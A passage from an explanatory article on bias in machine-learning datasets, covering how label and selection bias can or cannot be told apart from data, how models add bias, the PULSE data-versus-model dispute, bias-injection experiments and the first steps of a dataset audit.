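If men and women are equally likely to be qualified and label bias produced the gap, the data limit what their shared rate of qualification can be.

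In dataset 1, error rates are the same for all women. No woman with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so the assessors cannot have passed any unqualified women, and the ten women with positive labels must all be qualified. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so at least two-thirds of all the qualified women must have kept their positive labels. At most 15 women are therefore qualified, and the true rate for women is between 10/37 and 15/37, or 27 to 41 percent.

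By the same reasoning, every man's label must be correct, because all the men with doctorates have positive labels and none of those with bachelor's degrees do. The true rate for men must therefore be 45/63, or 71 percent. This is outside the range for women, which rules out the combination of equal overall rates and label bias.

In general, the true rate for each group must lie between these limits:

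1 − (share of negative labels)/(highest share of negative labels at any degree level)

(share of positive labels)/(highest share of positive labels at any degree level)

The check assumes that truly qualified people are more likely than unqualified ones to get a positive label. Without this assumption, an analyst could make the combination fit dataset 1 by supposing that the assessors had reversed every man's label.

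For dataset 2, the limits are 33 to 83 percent for men and 17 to 67 percent for women, so the two groups could share any rate from 33 to 67 percent. If the shared rate is 67 percent, the assessors may have failed a third of the qualified women and a sixth of the qualified men. If the shared rate is 33 percent, they may have passed a third of the unqualified men and a sixth of the unqualified women. Both histories produce the same dataset, but the wrong labels are negative in the first and positive in the second.

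If men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, label bias makes women's probability of a positive label a linear function of men's. In dataset 1, the women's share of positive labels is two-thirds of the men's at every degree level, so label bias is possible. In dataset 2, men with master's degrees and men with doctorates have the same share of positive labels, but women with those degrees do not, which rules out label bias. Selection bias would make women's odds of a positive label the same multiple of men's at every level, and neither dataset has that pattern.

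**Equal overall rates and selection bias.** No check can rule out this combination. Favier and colleagues prove that selection can produce any gap between groups with equal true rates, as long as the ratio *k*₊/*k*₋ differs enough between them. In the employer's data, the odds of a positive label are 1 in group A and 2/3 in group B, so the ratio only has to be 1.5 times as high in group A. This would happen if a third of group B's qualified people were missing. If group A's records were not known to be complete, the gap could also come from a true rate of 40 percent in both groups, with a third of group A's unqualified people missing.

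| Assumed world | Assumed bias in the data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal overall rates | Label bias | Ruled out | Possible |
| Equal overall rates | Selection bias | Possible | Possible |
| Equal rates at each degree level | Label bias | Possible | Ruled out |
| Equal rates at each degree level | Selection bias | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Unequal rates | None | Possible | Possible |

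The last row holds for every dataset, because the observed distribution could always be the true one.

These checks also require knowing the exact probabilities in the dataset, which Favier and colleagues acknowledge is hard. They adjusted dataset 1 so that the women's odds, not their shares, were two-thirds of the men's. Selection bias then fits perfectly, but label bias fits almost as well. A straight line through the figures for the other two degrees predicts that 38.9 percent of the women with doctorates have a positive label, and the actual share is 40 percent. With only 50 such women in the data, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

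With real data, an auditor can test whether group membership helps predict the outcome among people with the same features. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ran this test on US census survey data in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income above $50,000. The insurance result shows that the relationship between features and outcome differs between groups in these data, but not whether people's circumstances, their answers or their inclusion in the survey caused the difference. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such tests may be invalid under selection bias unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how selection worked.

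### Why a correct model can still show a gap

Even an auditor who had the correct model could not confirm that it was correct by checking whether its average predictions on selected data were equal for both groups. Suppose half of the 300 people in group B have features that give them a 0.9 probability of being qualified, and the other half have features that give them a 0.1 probability. The correct model's average score for the whole group is 0.5, the same as for group A.

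If a third of the qualified people are missing, 105 people remain from the high-scoring half and 145 from the low-scoring half. The model's average score for these 250 people is (105 × 0.9 + 145 × 0.1)/250, or 0.436. With no selection in group A, the groups' average scores in the data differ by 6.4 points, even though the model's scores are correct for everyone. Adding 6.4 points to each group B score would close this gap in the data but create an equal gap in the opposite direction in the target population.

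Label bias does not cause this problem because it leaves the mix of features unchanged, so a model's average predictions are the same on the biased data as in the fair world. Favier and colleagues use this difference to explain an earlier experiment by Michael Wick and colleagues, who generated fair data, added increasing amounts of bias, and compared six models. Under selection bias, models that minimized the gap on the biased data moved further from the fair distribution. A version that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample did not.

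Favier and colleagues' experiments with artificial data partly agreed with their theory. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions do not reveal group membership, had the best overall results under label bias but did poorly under selection bias. Reweighing, which weights people so that group and label are independent, in effect assumes a particular kind of selection bias. As expected, it failed to correct label bias, but it also did worse than expected against selection bias. Favier and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights.

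### From the data to a verdict

The argument that an auditor cannot read the source of a disparity from the data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dataset fixes only the observed distribution of features, groups and labels.
2. Several combinations of a true world and a biasing process can produce that distribution.
3. These combinations involve different kinds of bias.
4. An auditor who names one kind of bias as the source therefore needs outside evidence or an assumption.

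In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) support the second premise by arguing that, for any dataset, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit equally well but call for different corrections. They illustrate this with pairs of medical examples. In a set of brain scans, the rate of Alzheimer's disease varies with age because age is a real risk factor. In a set of skin images, the rate of disease varies with race because some groups have less access to the clinics that supply the images. Preventing a model from using group membership may help with the skin images, but with the brain scans it would discard information doctors need.

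*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* gives a mathematical example of two scenarios in which label, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's group with a feature such as a driving record, a practice many people would call profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is itself a feature, such as wealth, that differs between groups and directly affects whether people repay a loan. Even someone with access to every feature could not tell which scenario is real unless they knew what the features meant or how they affected one another.

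This also limits any score presented as detecting bias without outside data. The score may measure a real pattern, but attributing that pattern to a cause requires an assumption.

### Does domain knowledge solve the problem?

One objection is that auditors usually know what the columns mean and how the institution collected the data, which can make most of the possible histories implausible. For example, selection from groups with equal positive rates could explain the gap in Hinnefeld and colleagues' records (54 percent positive for white citizens, 12 percent for black citizens) only if the ratio *k*₊/*k*₋ were 8.5 times as high for white citizens. Someone who knew how the agency compiled the records might be able to rule that out.

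The objection is right about practice, but it is consistent with the argument, because domain knowledge is evidence from outside the data. Sometimes the necessary fact is simple. For example, a hospital's coding rules will show whether its records count untested patients as healthy, as in the process that Chang and Wiens describe. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, accept that the problem may be manageable in fields where datasets have a common causal structure and clear sources of bias. They do not think medical imaging is such a field, because scanners, patients and diagnostic procedures vary too much.

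Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show how much a single piece of domain knowledge can add. Without assumptions, a rare condition looks the same in the records as a common one that doctors often miss. Their method assumes that there are no false diagnoses, that doctors are equally likely to catch every case within a group, and that the same symptoms mean the same risk in every group. Here is an invented example:

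| Symptoms | Group A: patients | Group A: diagnosed | Group B: patients | Group B: diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40 (40%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Mild | 900 | 90 (10%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) |

The condition is about 1.5 times as common in group B as in group A, although group B has fewer diagnoses (95 compared with 130). Group B patients are half as likely to have a diagnosis as group A patients with the same symptoms, so doctors must be catching half as large a share of group B's cases. Doubling group B's total to correct for this gives 190 diagnoses to compare with group A's 130. This method cannot show how common the condition is in either group, because doctors might be catching all of group A's cases or only half.

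Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to hospital records of intimate partner violence, which doctors diagnose in only an estimated 25 percent of cases. They also provide ways to check the method's assumptions. For example, if a more flexible model predicts diagnoses better, at least one assumption is probably wrong. If it doesn't, the assumptions could still be wrong. One plausible violation is that the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common. When this happened in their simulations, the method underestimated the disparity, so its estimate was still useful as a lower bound.

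Other researchers have worked out which assumptions are enough. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), an analyst can recover the probability of an outcome given certain features from selected data if, and only if, selection is independent of the outcome among people with those features, which the analyst judges from a causal diagram. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, give conditions for recovering a treatment's average effect from a selected sample, such as a biobank whose volunteers are unusually healthy. These conditions are weaker than earlier ones but still concern who gets the treatment and who enters the sample. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that causal methods for removing label bias are very sensitive to the structure of the diagram, which analysts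 usually cannot verify empirically.

Gathering direct evidence can be better than refining an assumption. The employer could have 30 of the 60 people marked unqualified in group B independently reassessed. About five would be found qualified if the gap came from label bias, and none if it came from historical or selection bias. To distinguish historical bias from selection bias, the employer would also need information about people who never applied.

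### If bias depends on more than group and label

Favier and colleagues assume that bias depends only on group and true label. They call this a "banality of evil" principle and acknowledge that it is a simplification. The chance of a wrong label or a missing record can also depend on a person's features. For example, doctors decide whom to test partly from symptoms, and police find more offenses in some neighborhoods than in others.

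Without the simplification, the data are less informative because more histories can produce the same table. The check on dataset 1 ruled out label bias in a world of equal overall qualification rates, but it assumed the same error rates for all women. Suppose the assessors instead rejected every woman with only a bachelor's degree, and 16 of those 20 women were qualified. Then 26 of the 37 women, or 70 percent, were qualified, compared with 71 percent of the men, so label bias with almost equal overall rates could have produced the data.

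Real datasets can also have several biases at once. In the employer's data, group B might have had 110 people, 55 of them qualified. If ten of the qualified people never applied and five others were wrongly labeled negative, the data would also have 40 positive and 60 negative labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* examined 14 standard datasets for proxy labels, selection bias and the effects of an institution's other policies, such as a bank's interest rates, which can affect whether borrowers repay. It found at least two of these problems in 92 percent of the datasets and all three in 61 percent.

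Knowing that each bias is small may not be enough to make a fairness check reliable. *The Fragility of Fairness* tested a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a standard dataset of American incomes. When up to 5 percent of people could have wrong labels and up to 5 percent of the population could be missing, the largest violation of equalized odds consistent with the data was the maximum possible. To narrow such worst-case limits, the paper advises analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, so they can see which ones produce the result.

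## How dataset bias differs from model bias

A model might treat groups unequally even if its training data were free of historical, selection and label bias. Model bias is unequal performance or treatment that comes from the learning method, the objective or the use of the model, not from the data. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) shows that a model that reproduces every label has the same gap in positive rates between groups as the labels. Almost all models make errors, which can make the gap in their predictions larger or smaller than the gap in the data.

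Suppose a lender has complete and correct records of 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 people in each group repay. People in group A have long credit histories, so the model gives 50 of them a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other 50 a 10 percent chance. People in group B have histories too short to help predict repayment, so the model gives all of them a 50 percent chance. Every probability is correct. But if the lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 60 percent, it approves 50 people from group A and nobody from group B, although both groups repay equally often.

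### How models add bias

Some models are too simple to fit every group they are used on. Suppose a blood test indicates a disease at readings of 50 or more in group A but 40 or more in group B, and a tenth of each group has a reading in between. A clinic has accurate records of 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. A model with a single cutoff makes the fewest errors at 50, where it misses 10 ill patients in group B. A cutoff of 40 would cause 90 false alarms in group A. Suresh and Guttag call this problem aggregation bias. A model with a separate cutoff for each group would make no errors on the same data.

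More data would not help the simple model. If the clinic had 900 patients from each group, with readings spread evenly between 40 and 50, any cutoff in that range would cause 90 errors. Moving the cutoff would only change how those errors were divided between the groups.

The objective also affects the result. The clinic's model minimizes total errors, so 90 errors in the larger group outweigh 10 in the smaller one. If the developer had instead trained it to minimize the average of the two groups' error rates, the cutoffs of 40 and 50 would have been equally good.

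Compressing a model can make it less accurate for small groups with little effect on overall accuracy. Developers often shrink a neural network by pruning it, or removing connections that contribute little to its predictions. A connection that matters only for rare cases contributes little on average. If a group makes up 1 percent of the test set and accuracy for that group falls from 90 to 60 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while disproportionately harming performance on underrepresented features.

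Models can also amplify a correlation beyond its strength in the data. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues reported that women were 67 percent of the cooks in their training pictures, but the trained model labeled 84 percent of cooks as women. This can happen when a model has to give one answer per picture. Suppose half of the pictures show the cook clearly, and the model labels those correctly. In the other half, it can detect only that someone is cooking, so "woman" is always the best guess. It will then label (67 + 100)/2 = 83.5 percent of the cooks as women. A cutoff can also amplify a difference, as at the clinic whose groups differed by 15 points in recorded illness but by 30 points in appointments.

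Other problems begin only after a model is released. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021) describes research on judges in Kentucky who used a tool that made bail recommendations. When the tool recommended granting bail, the judges overrode it more often for black defendants than for white ones. Better training data would not have changed how the judges responded. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) treats failures in the use of a classifier as a separate category from faulty data and badly specified models. The use itself may also be harmful, as *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* illustrates with a hypothetical tool for lenders built from purely unbiased data.

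### Splitting an error gap into three parts

A gap in error rates between groups does not show whether an institution needs a different model, data on more people, or more features. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) address this by splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance. The definitions of these terms assume that the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size.

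- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make.
- **Bias** is the error that comes from the difference between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. (This is a statistical term and does not refer to bias in the dataset.)
- **Variance** is the error that comes from differences between the predictions of models trained on different samples.

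The gap between groups A and B is then the sum of three differences:

error gap = (*N*_B − *N*_A) + (*B*_B − *B*_A) + (*V*_B − *V*_A)

For example, suppose that 20 percent of patients in group A and 40 percent in group B will have a complication, and that no recorded feature distinguishes the patients within a group. A model predicts a risk of 0.2 for group A whatever sample it learns from. For group B, it predicts 0.1 after learning from half of the samples and 0.3 after learning from the other half, so its average prediction is 0.2, although the true risk is 0.4. The table shows the average squared errors.

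| Part | Group A | Group B | Gap | What could reduce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | More features |
| Bias | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | More people from group B |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.13 | |

The noise in group B is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because the outcome is uncertain even for someone who knows the true risk. The bias is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. A similar formula holds for the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, but its terms need weights. Variance can reduce the error rate where the typical prediction is wrong, because some training samples will then produce a correct prediction.

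With a perfect model and unlimited patients, the gap would still be 0.08. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors in both unless it has more information about each person or predicts less well than it could. The lender has this problem with group B. Adding more borrowers with equally short histories to the data would not help, but adding records of borrowers' rent payments might.

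In practice, an analyst can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Separating noise from bias is difficult when there are many features, but noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when an analyst compares two models on the same data. Analysts can also plot each group's error against the number of training examples *n* and fit a curve:

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

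The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, while *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If the two groups have different values of *δ*, collecting more of the same data will not close the gap.

Chen and colleagues trained models on increasingly large samples of the Adult income data. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40 percent. The fitted curves suggested that gaps of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives would remain with unlimited data. Noise may explain part of these remaining gaps, since one method estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women.

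Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with especially large gaps in error rates, to find where new features might help. In executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41 percent of high-income women and 16 percent of high-income men. In other jobs, it missed 54 percent of the women and 46 percent of the men. They suggest that "managerial" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay well, so dividing it into more specific jobs could help. In a model that predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups.

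On a dataset of book reviews, a model's squared error in predicting ratings was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the difference.

The decomposition treats the recorded labels as correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels from their study. If assessors consistently fail qualified people from one group, the "best possible prediction" is the one that best predicts those decisions. A model could therefore have no bias, no variance and equal noise in both groups, but still reject qualified people from one of them.

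### The dispute over data and models

In June 2020, a user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a system that generates sharp faces from blurred ones, and the system produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed a training set of mostly white faces and said the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

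The two agreed more about the causes than these remarks suggest. According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, LeCun replied that he had not meant data were the only cause. He listed features, model architecture, the objective and deployment as others, but maintained that data were the primary source in modern systems. Earlier systems relied on hand-designed features, which could introduce bias, whereas deep learning systems learn their features from raw inputs.

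The best argument for LeCun's view is that a general-purpose architecture contains nothing about race or sex. He argued that choosing one type of neural network over another will not make a system favor a particular kind of person. The Senegal example supports this, because changing only the data would reverse which group the system favored. There is also some direct evidence from VentureBeat, which reported that an analysis of part of the training set had found far more white women and men than Black women. PULSE's developers also blamed the imbalance. When they trained the system on more diverse data, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. Showing how much the data mattered would require comparing these figures with the original system's accuracy on the same faces.

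The strongest opposing argument is that the same data can produce very different results depending on how developers use them. The researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even if PULSE learned from the entire American population, minimizing squared error would make almost everyone look white, while minimizing absolute error might make more people look Black. The choice of penalty does matter, but in a simple case it has the opposite effect. Suppose a blurred face could belong to any of ten people, seven with a skin brightness of 0.8 and three with a brightness of 0.2. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 0.62. The guess with the smallest average absolute error is the median, 0.8, which would be the same however dark the other three people's skin was.

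In her 2021 *Patterns* paper, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker argued against a purely data-based view of bias. According to FinRegLab's summary, she argues that real data are always messy and that developers cannot anticipate every feature that might cause bias. *Bias in the Machine?* explains that, in Hooker's view, fixing bias through data requires developers to know in advance which attributes will be involved in harm and to have complete and reliable labels for them. The gap that hairstyles caused in Sony's face benchmark shows how easily the first requirement can fail.

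Hooker wants developers to examine their own choices, such as how long to train a model. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can leave a small group's patterns unlearned. Another choice is whether to use differential privacy, which protects individuals by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding random noise. This can make a small group's patterns harder to learn, because the group has few records to offset the limits and noise.

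Early stopping, privacy protection and pruning mostly harm groups that are rare in the data, so these examples are consistent with the claim that data are important. They also show that data and design interact. In such cases, the data may largely determine which group a model serves badly, while the design determines how badly. It may then be impossible to say what share of the harm comes from each, since changing either could remove it. When LeCun proposed showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category, Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was also an algorithmic choice.

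Part of the dispute was about responsibility. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that blaming the data excuses designers from thinking about the assumptions in their algorithms. The data probably were a major cause of PULSE's bias, but its developers also chose the data, so his objection is a reason to avoid calling even a case like this "a data problem".

### Injecting bias on purpose

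The effects of different biases are hard to separate in real data. To separate them, researchers can add a known amount of bias to a training set and leave the test set unchanged. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. To create underrepresentation, they randomly removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times.

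The table shows the average equal opportunity difference, defined here as the share of actual positives that the model found in the advantaged group minus the share it found in the disadvantaged group. The results for tabular data come from logistic regression, and those for X-rays and skin images come from neural networks.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
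|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS: African-American defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment): non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays: women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images: people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

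In the Adult dataset, removing 80 percent of the women hardly changed the gap, but flipping a fifth of women's positive labels changed it as much as removing every woman. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasized underrepresentation in training data and that label bias is usually more serious.

The COMPAS row is misleading on its own. A positive label there means that the defendant did not reoffend. Changing all of the African-American defendants' positive labels to negative reduced the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified from 68 to 7 percent among African-American defendants, but also from 85 to 22 percent among white defendants. With a support vector classifier instead, both shares fell to zero. The equal opportunity difference was therefore also zero, which is a perfect score, even though the model was useless for both groups.

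Proxy features help explain which groups are harmed. Ceccon and colleagues left out the group column, then trained a second model to predict group membership from the other features. The second model's AUC, which is also part of their proposed Data Bias Profile, measures how much the proxies reveal. It was 0.93 for sex in Adult and almost 1 for sex in the X-rays, but only about 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables. If proxies are strong, a model can learn the false labels as a pattern specific to one group. If they are weak, it applies part of the error to everyone, so comparing groups may not reveal the label bias.

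Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely correlated with group membership, one at a time. As the remaining proxies in the Adult dataset became weaker, flipped labels had less effect on the gap between women and men. But removing proxies does not correct the labels, so a smaller gap does not mean the model correctly identifies more high-income women.

They also compared two training sets. One included the whole disadvantaged group but with a fifth of its positive labels flipped, and the other left the group out. Leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of eight comparisons, but in most of them the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions. The clearest case was unmarried people in Adult, where leaving them out reduced the gap by 0.13. The false labels do not explain all of that reduction, because leaving out correctly labeled unmarried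 people had already reduced the gap by 0.07. The experiment shows that adding mislabeled people can hurt their group, but not that it usually does.

### When representation matters

The number of people in a group, as well as their share of the data, explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the evidence that larger and more balanced datasets reduce gaps. After Ceccon and colleagues removed 80 percent of the women from Adult, well over a thousand remained, enough for logistic regression to learn a fairly simple relationship. Chen and colleagues started with only 1,000 people, of whom about 330 would have been women. Both results make sense if each additional person helps less as a group grows.

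A second factor is whether a model can learn about one group from another group's data. If education and working hours predict income in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn a lot about women from data on men. A face classifier may need examples of darker-skinned women to learn which details distinguish them, which could help explain the error rates in *Gender Shades*. On the skin images, removing just 20 percent of the people with dark skin changed the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases) from 1 point in their favor to 3 points against them, but the equal opportunity difference barely changed.

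Model bias also depends on which people are missing from the data. In their student records from online courses, Legast and colleagues found that randomly removing men had almost no effect on the models, even after they took away the most predictive features. They then removed mainly men with low scores, to imitate a field in which less qualified members of one group do not apply. This also had little effect when the models had all 17 features. With only nine less predictive features, the models relied more on students' sex and became less fair. In a separate dataset of only 649 students, selective removal reduced fairness even with all the features.

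Random underrepresentation is therefore least harmful when a dataset is large, the features are informative and the same patterns hold for every group. Institutions do not always know whether their data meet these conditions, and underrepresentation is rarely random. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that an institution with only a few accurate records from a group keep those records for testing, because it cannot measure how badly a model performs for a group that is missing from the test set.

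The "unbiased" test sets in their experiments were random samples of the original data, so any bias already in Adult or COMPAS remained in them. The results therefore measure the effect of additional bias, not total bias.

### Accuracy measured on the wrong labels

If the test labels are biased, a model that has to treat groups equally may only appear to lose accuracy. Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off because this requirement usually lowers a model's accuracy on the test set. The employer's assessors marked 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B as qualified. One model copies the assessors' labels. Another selects everyone they marked as qualified plus ten people in group B whom they failed, so it selects 50 people from each group. The table shows each model's accuracy for group B.

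| Model | On the recorded labels | If the assessors wrongly failed those ten people | If the assessors were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Selects 50 from each group | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Equal selection seems to lower accuracy by ten points when measured against the recorded labels. That drop is real if the labels are right and the gap between groups reflects historical bias, but if the labels are wrong, equal selection raises accuracy by ten points.

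Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), showed experimentally that label bias can reverse the measured relationship between fairness and accuracy. They treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS dataset as the truth, selected a subset in which both groups had the same rate of reoffending, and then added label bias. They trained a series of models that differed in how strongly they enforced equal selection rates. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

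They repeated the test without equalizing the groups' rates of reoffending. Enforcing equal selection then reduced accuracy at first, because it wrongly treated those rates as equal. Once they had added enough label bias, enforcing equal selection improved accuracy again, possibly because it now corrected more error than it introduced.

Wick and colleagues assume that the true labels are fair, and their main result is that fairness then improves accuracy. They answer the possible objection that this is circular by pointing out that fairness does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that guesses at random is also fair. The assumption makes it possible for fairness and accuracy to improve together, and the experiment tests whether they do. But the experiment cannot show how often the assumption holds outside simulations.

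The version of their model that withstood selection bias adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = loss on labeled data + *η*(*p̄*_A − *p̄*_B)²

Here *p̄*_A and *p̄*_B are the average predicted probabilities for each group in a separate unlabeled sample, and *η* sets the strength of the penalty. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but one reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabeled data are fair and that such data may be hard to find (NeurIPS, 2019). According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the ideas are good but the experimental evidence is weak.

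Legast and colleagues provide stronger evidence from tests of eight bias-repair methods on real student records. Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the original test data, but their ranking could reverse on biased test data. In one of the online-course datasets, a developer who chose a method by its score on the biased test set would have picked the wrong one. The two methods that best corrected label bias scored poorly there, while others that scored well had lost much of their true accuracy.

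Some trade-offs remain even with perfect labels. The student records had nearly equal pass rates across groups, so selecting at equal rates was already close to matching the actual outcomes. Where accurate records show unequal need, as with rental assistance in Allegheny County, equalizing predictions makes them less accurate. If one group's outcomes are noisier, equalizing error rates without new features means making worse predictions for some people.

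### Matching the repair to the bias

Legast and colleagues also compared how well each repair worked against different kinds of bias. Besides label bias, they studied "self-selection", in which mainly low-scoring men were missing, and "malicious selection", in which men who had passed and women who had failed were missing. The table summarizes five of the eight methods.

| Repair | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
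|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing people by group and label | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
| Removing the group column | Helped | Nearly restored the fair result | Nearly restored the fair result |
| Massaging: change borderline training labels until groups have equal rates | Helped | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
| Reject option: change uncertain predictions until groups have equal rates | Nearly restored the fair result | Added unfairness | Added unfairness |
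| Equalized odds post-processing: change some predictions to equalize error rates | No clear benefit, or harm | No clear benefit, or harm | No clear benefit, or harm |

Most of these results follow from what each method assumes. Massaging changes labels and the reject option changes predictions, which makes sense if some of them are wrong. Under selection bias, the remaining labels are correct, so massaging adds label bias to data that had none. Self-selection makes this worse because the men who remain have better results than men in general. Both methods can only change men's outcomes from fail to pass and women's from pass to fail, so they widen the gap. Equalized odds post-processing depends on error rates, which biased labels distort.

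Removing the group column may not work as well on other data. Sex had almost no connection with passing in the original records, so removing it took nothing useful from the models. Legast and colleagues expect the method to work less well when other features are strongly correlated with group membership, as they are in the Adult dataset.

The evidence on reweighing is less consistent. Favier and colleagues interpret the results in *Unlocking Fairness* as showing that reweighing addresses selection bias but not label bias. But in that paper, Wick and colleagues found that reweighing overcorrected as selection bias increased, until the model was unfair to the other group. Their training data also had a fixed amount of label bias, whereas Legast and colleagues added one bias at a time, so the combination of biases may explain part of the difference between their results.

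## How to measure bias in a dataset before training

A dataset audit systematically examines where a dataset came from, whom it covers and how its labels were produced. Auditors do this before training, while there is still time to change the label or collect more records. The table lists five steps, roughly from the cheapest evidence to the most expensive.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
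|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended outcome, the target population and the origin of the records | Proxy labels, excluded groups, selective labels | Faults that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| 2. Compare the dataset's composition with reference data | Underrepresentation, combinations of features with too few people | Unusual people within a group, wrong labels |
| 3. Compare label rates by group | The size of a disparity | Its cause |
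| 4. Test what the features reveal | Proxy features and misleading shortcuts | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| 5. Check a sample of the labels | Label bias | Errors that the checkers share, people outside the dataset |

### Step 1: Document the purpose and origin

Suppose a health service wants to use data from one city hospital to predict which patients have kidney disease when family doctors refer them for a kidney check. The intended outcome is kidney disease, but the recorded label is a diagnosis code that a doctor entered within a year. The target population is everyone in the region whom a family doctor refers for a check, but the records cover only people who came to this hospital.

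Writing this down reveals two risks before any calculation. Patients who never completed their tests have no diagnosis code, so they count as healthy. People from rural areas may be missing from the data because they went to other hospitals.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for this step in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet. Their questions fall under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists examples, including how the creators acquired the data, who collected it, and whether its composition could affect later uses. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and warn against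 treating them as a checklist.

Dataset documentation is often least complete where an auditor most needs it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets had the most complete information on uses and motivation, and the least on collection and processing. The collection and processing sections cover how people came to be in the dataset and how they were labeled.

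Medicine has its own standards. More than 350 experts in 58 countries contributed to the recommendations on health datasets that call for a warning on proxy labels, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) evaluates that documentation with a tool called BEAMRAD.

Even a complete datasheet contains only what its writers know. Doctors who test one group less often than another may be unaware of it.

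### Step 2: Compare the composition with reference data

The auditor next compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that this requires a good estimate of that population. For the kidney model, referral records from family doctors would be a better reference than a census. Older people need more kidney checks, so compared with a census they would look overrepresented even in a perfect sample.

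An auditor can also compare parts of the dataset with one another. In an example from the pathology recommendations, the slide scanner used should not vary with patients' age, although diagnoses may.

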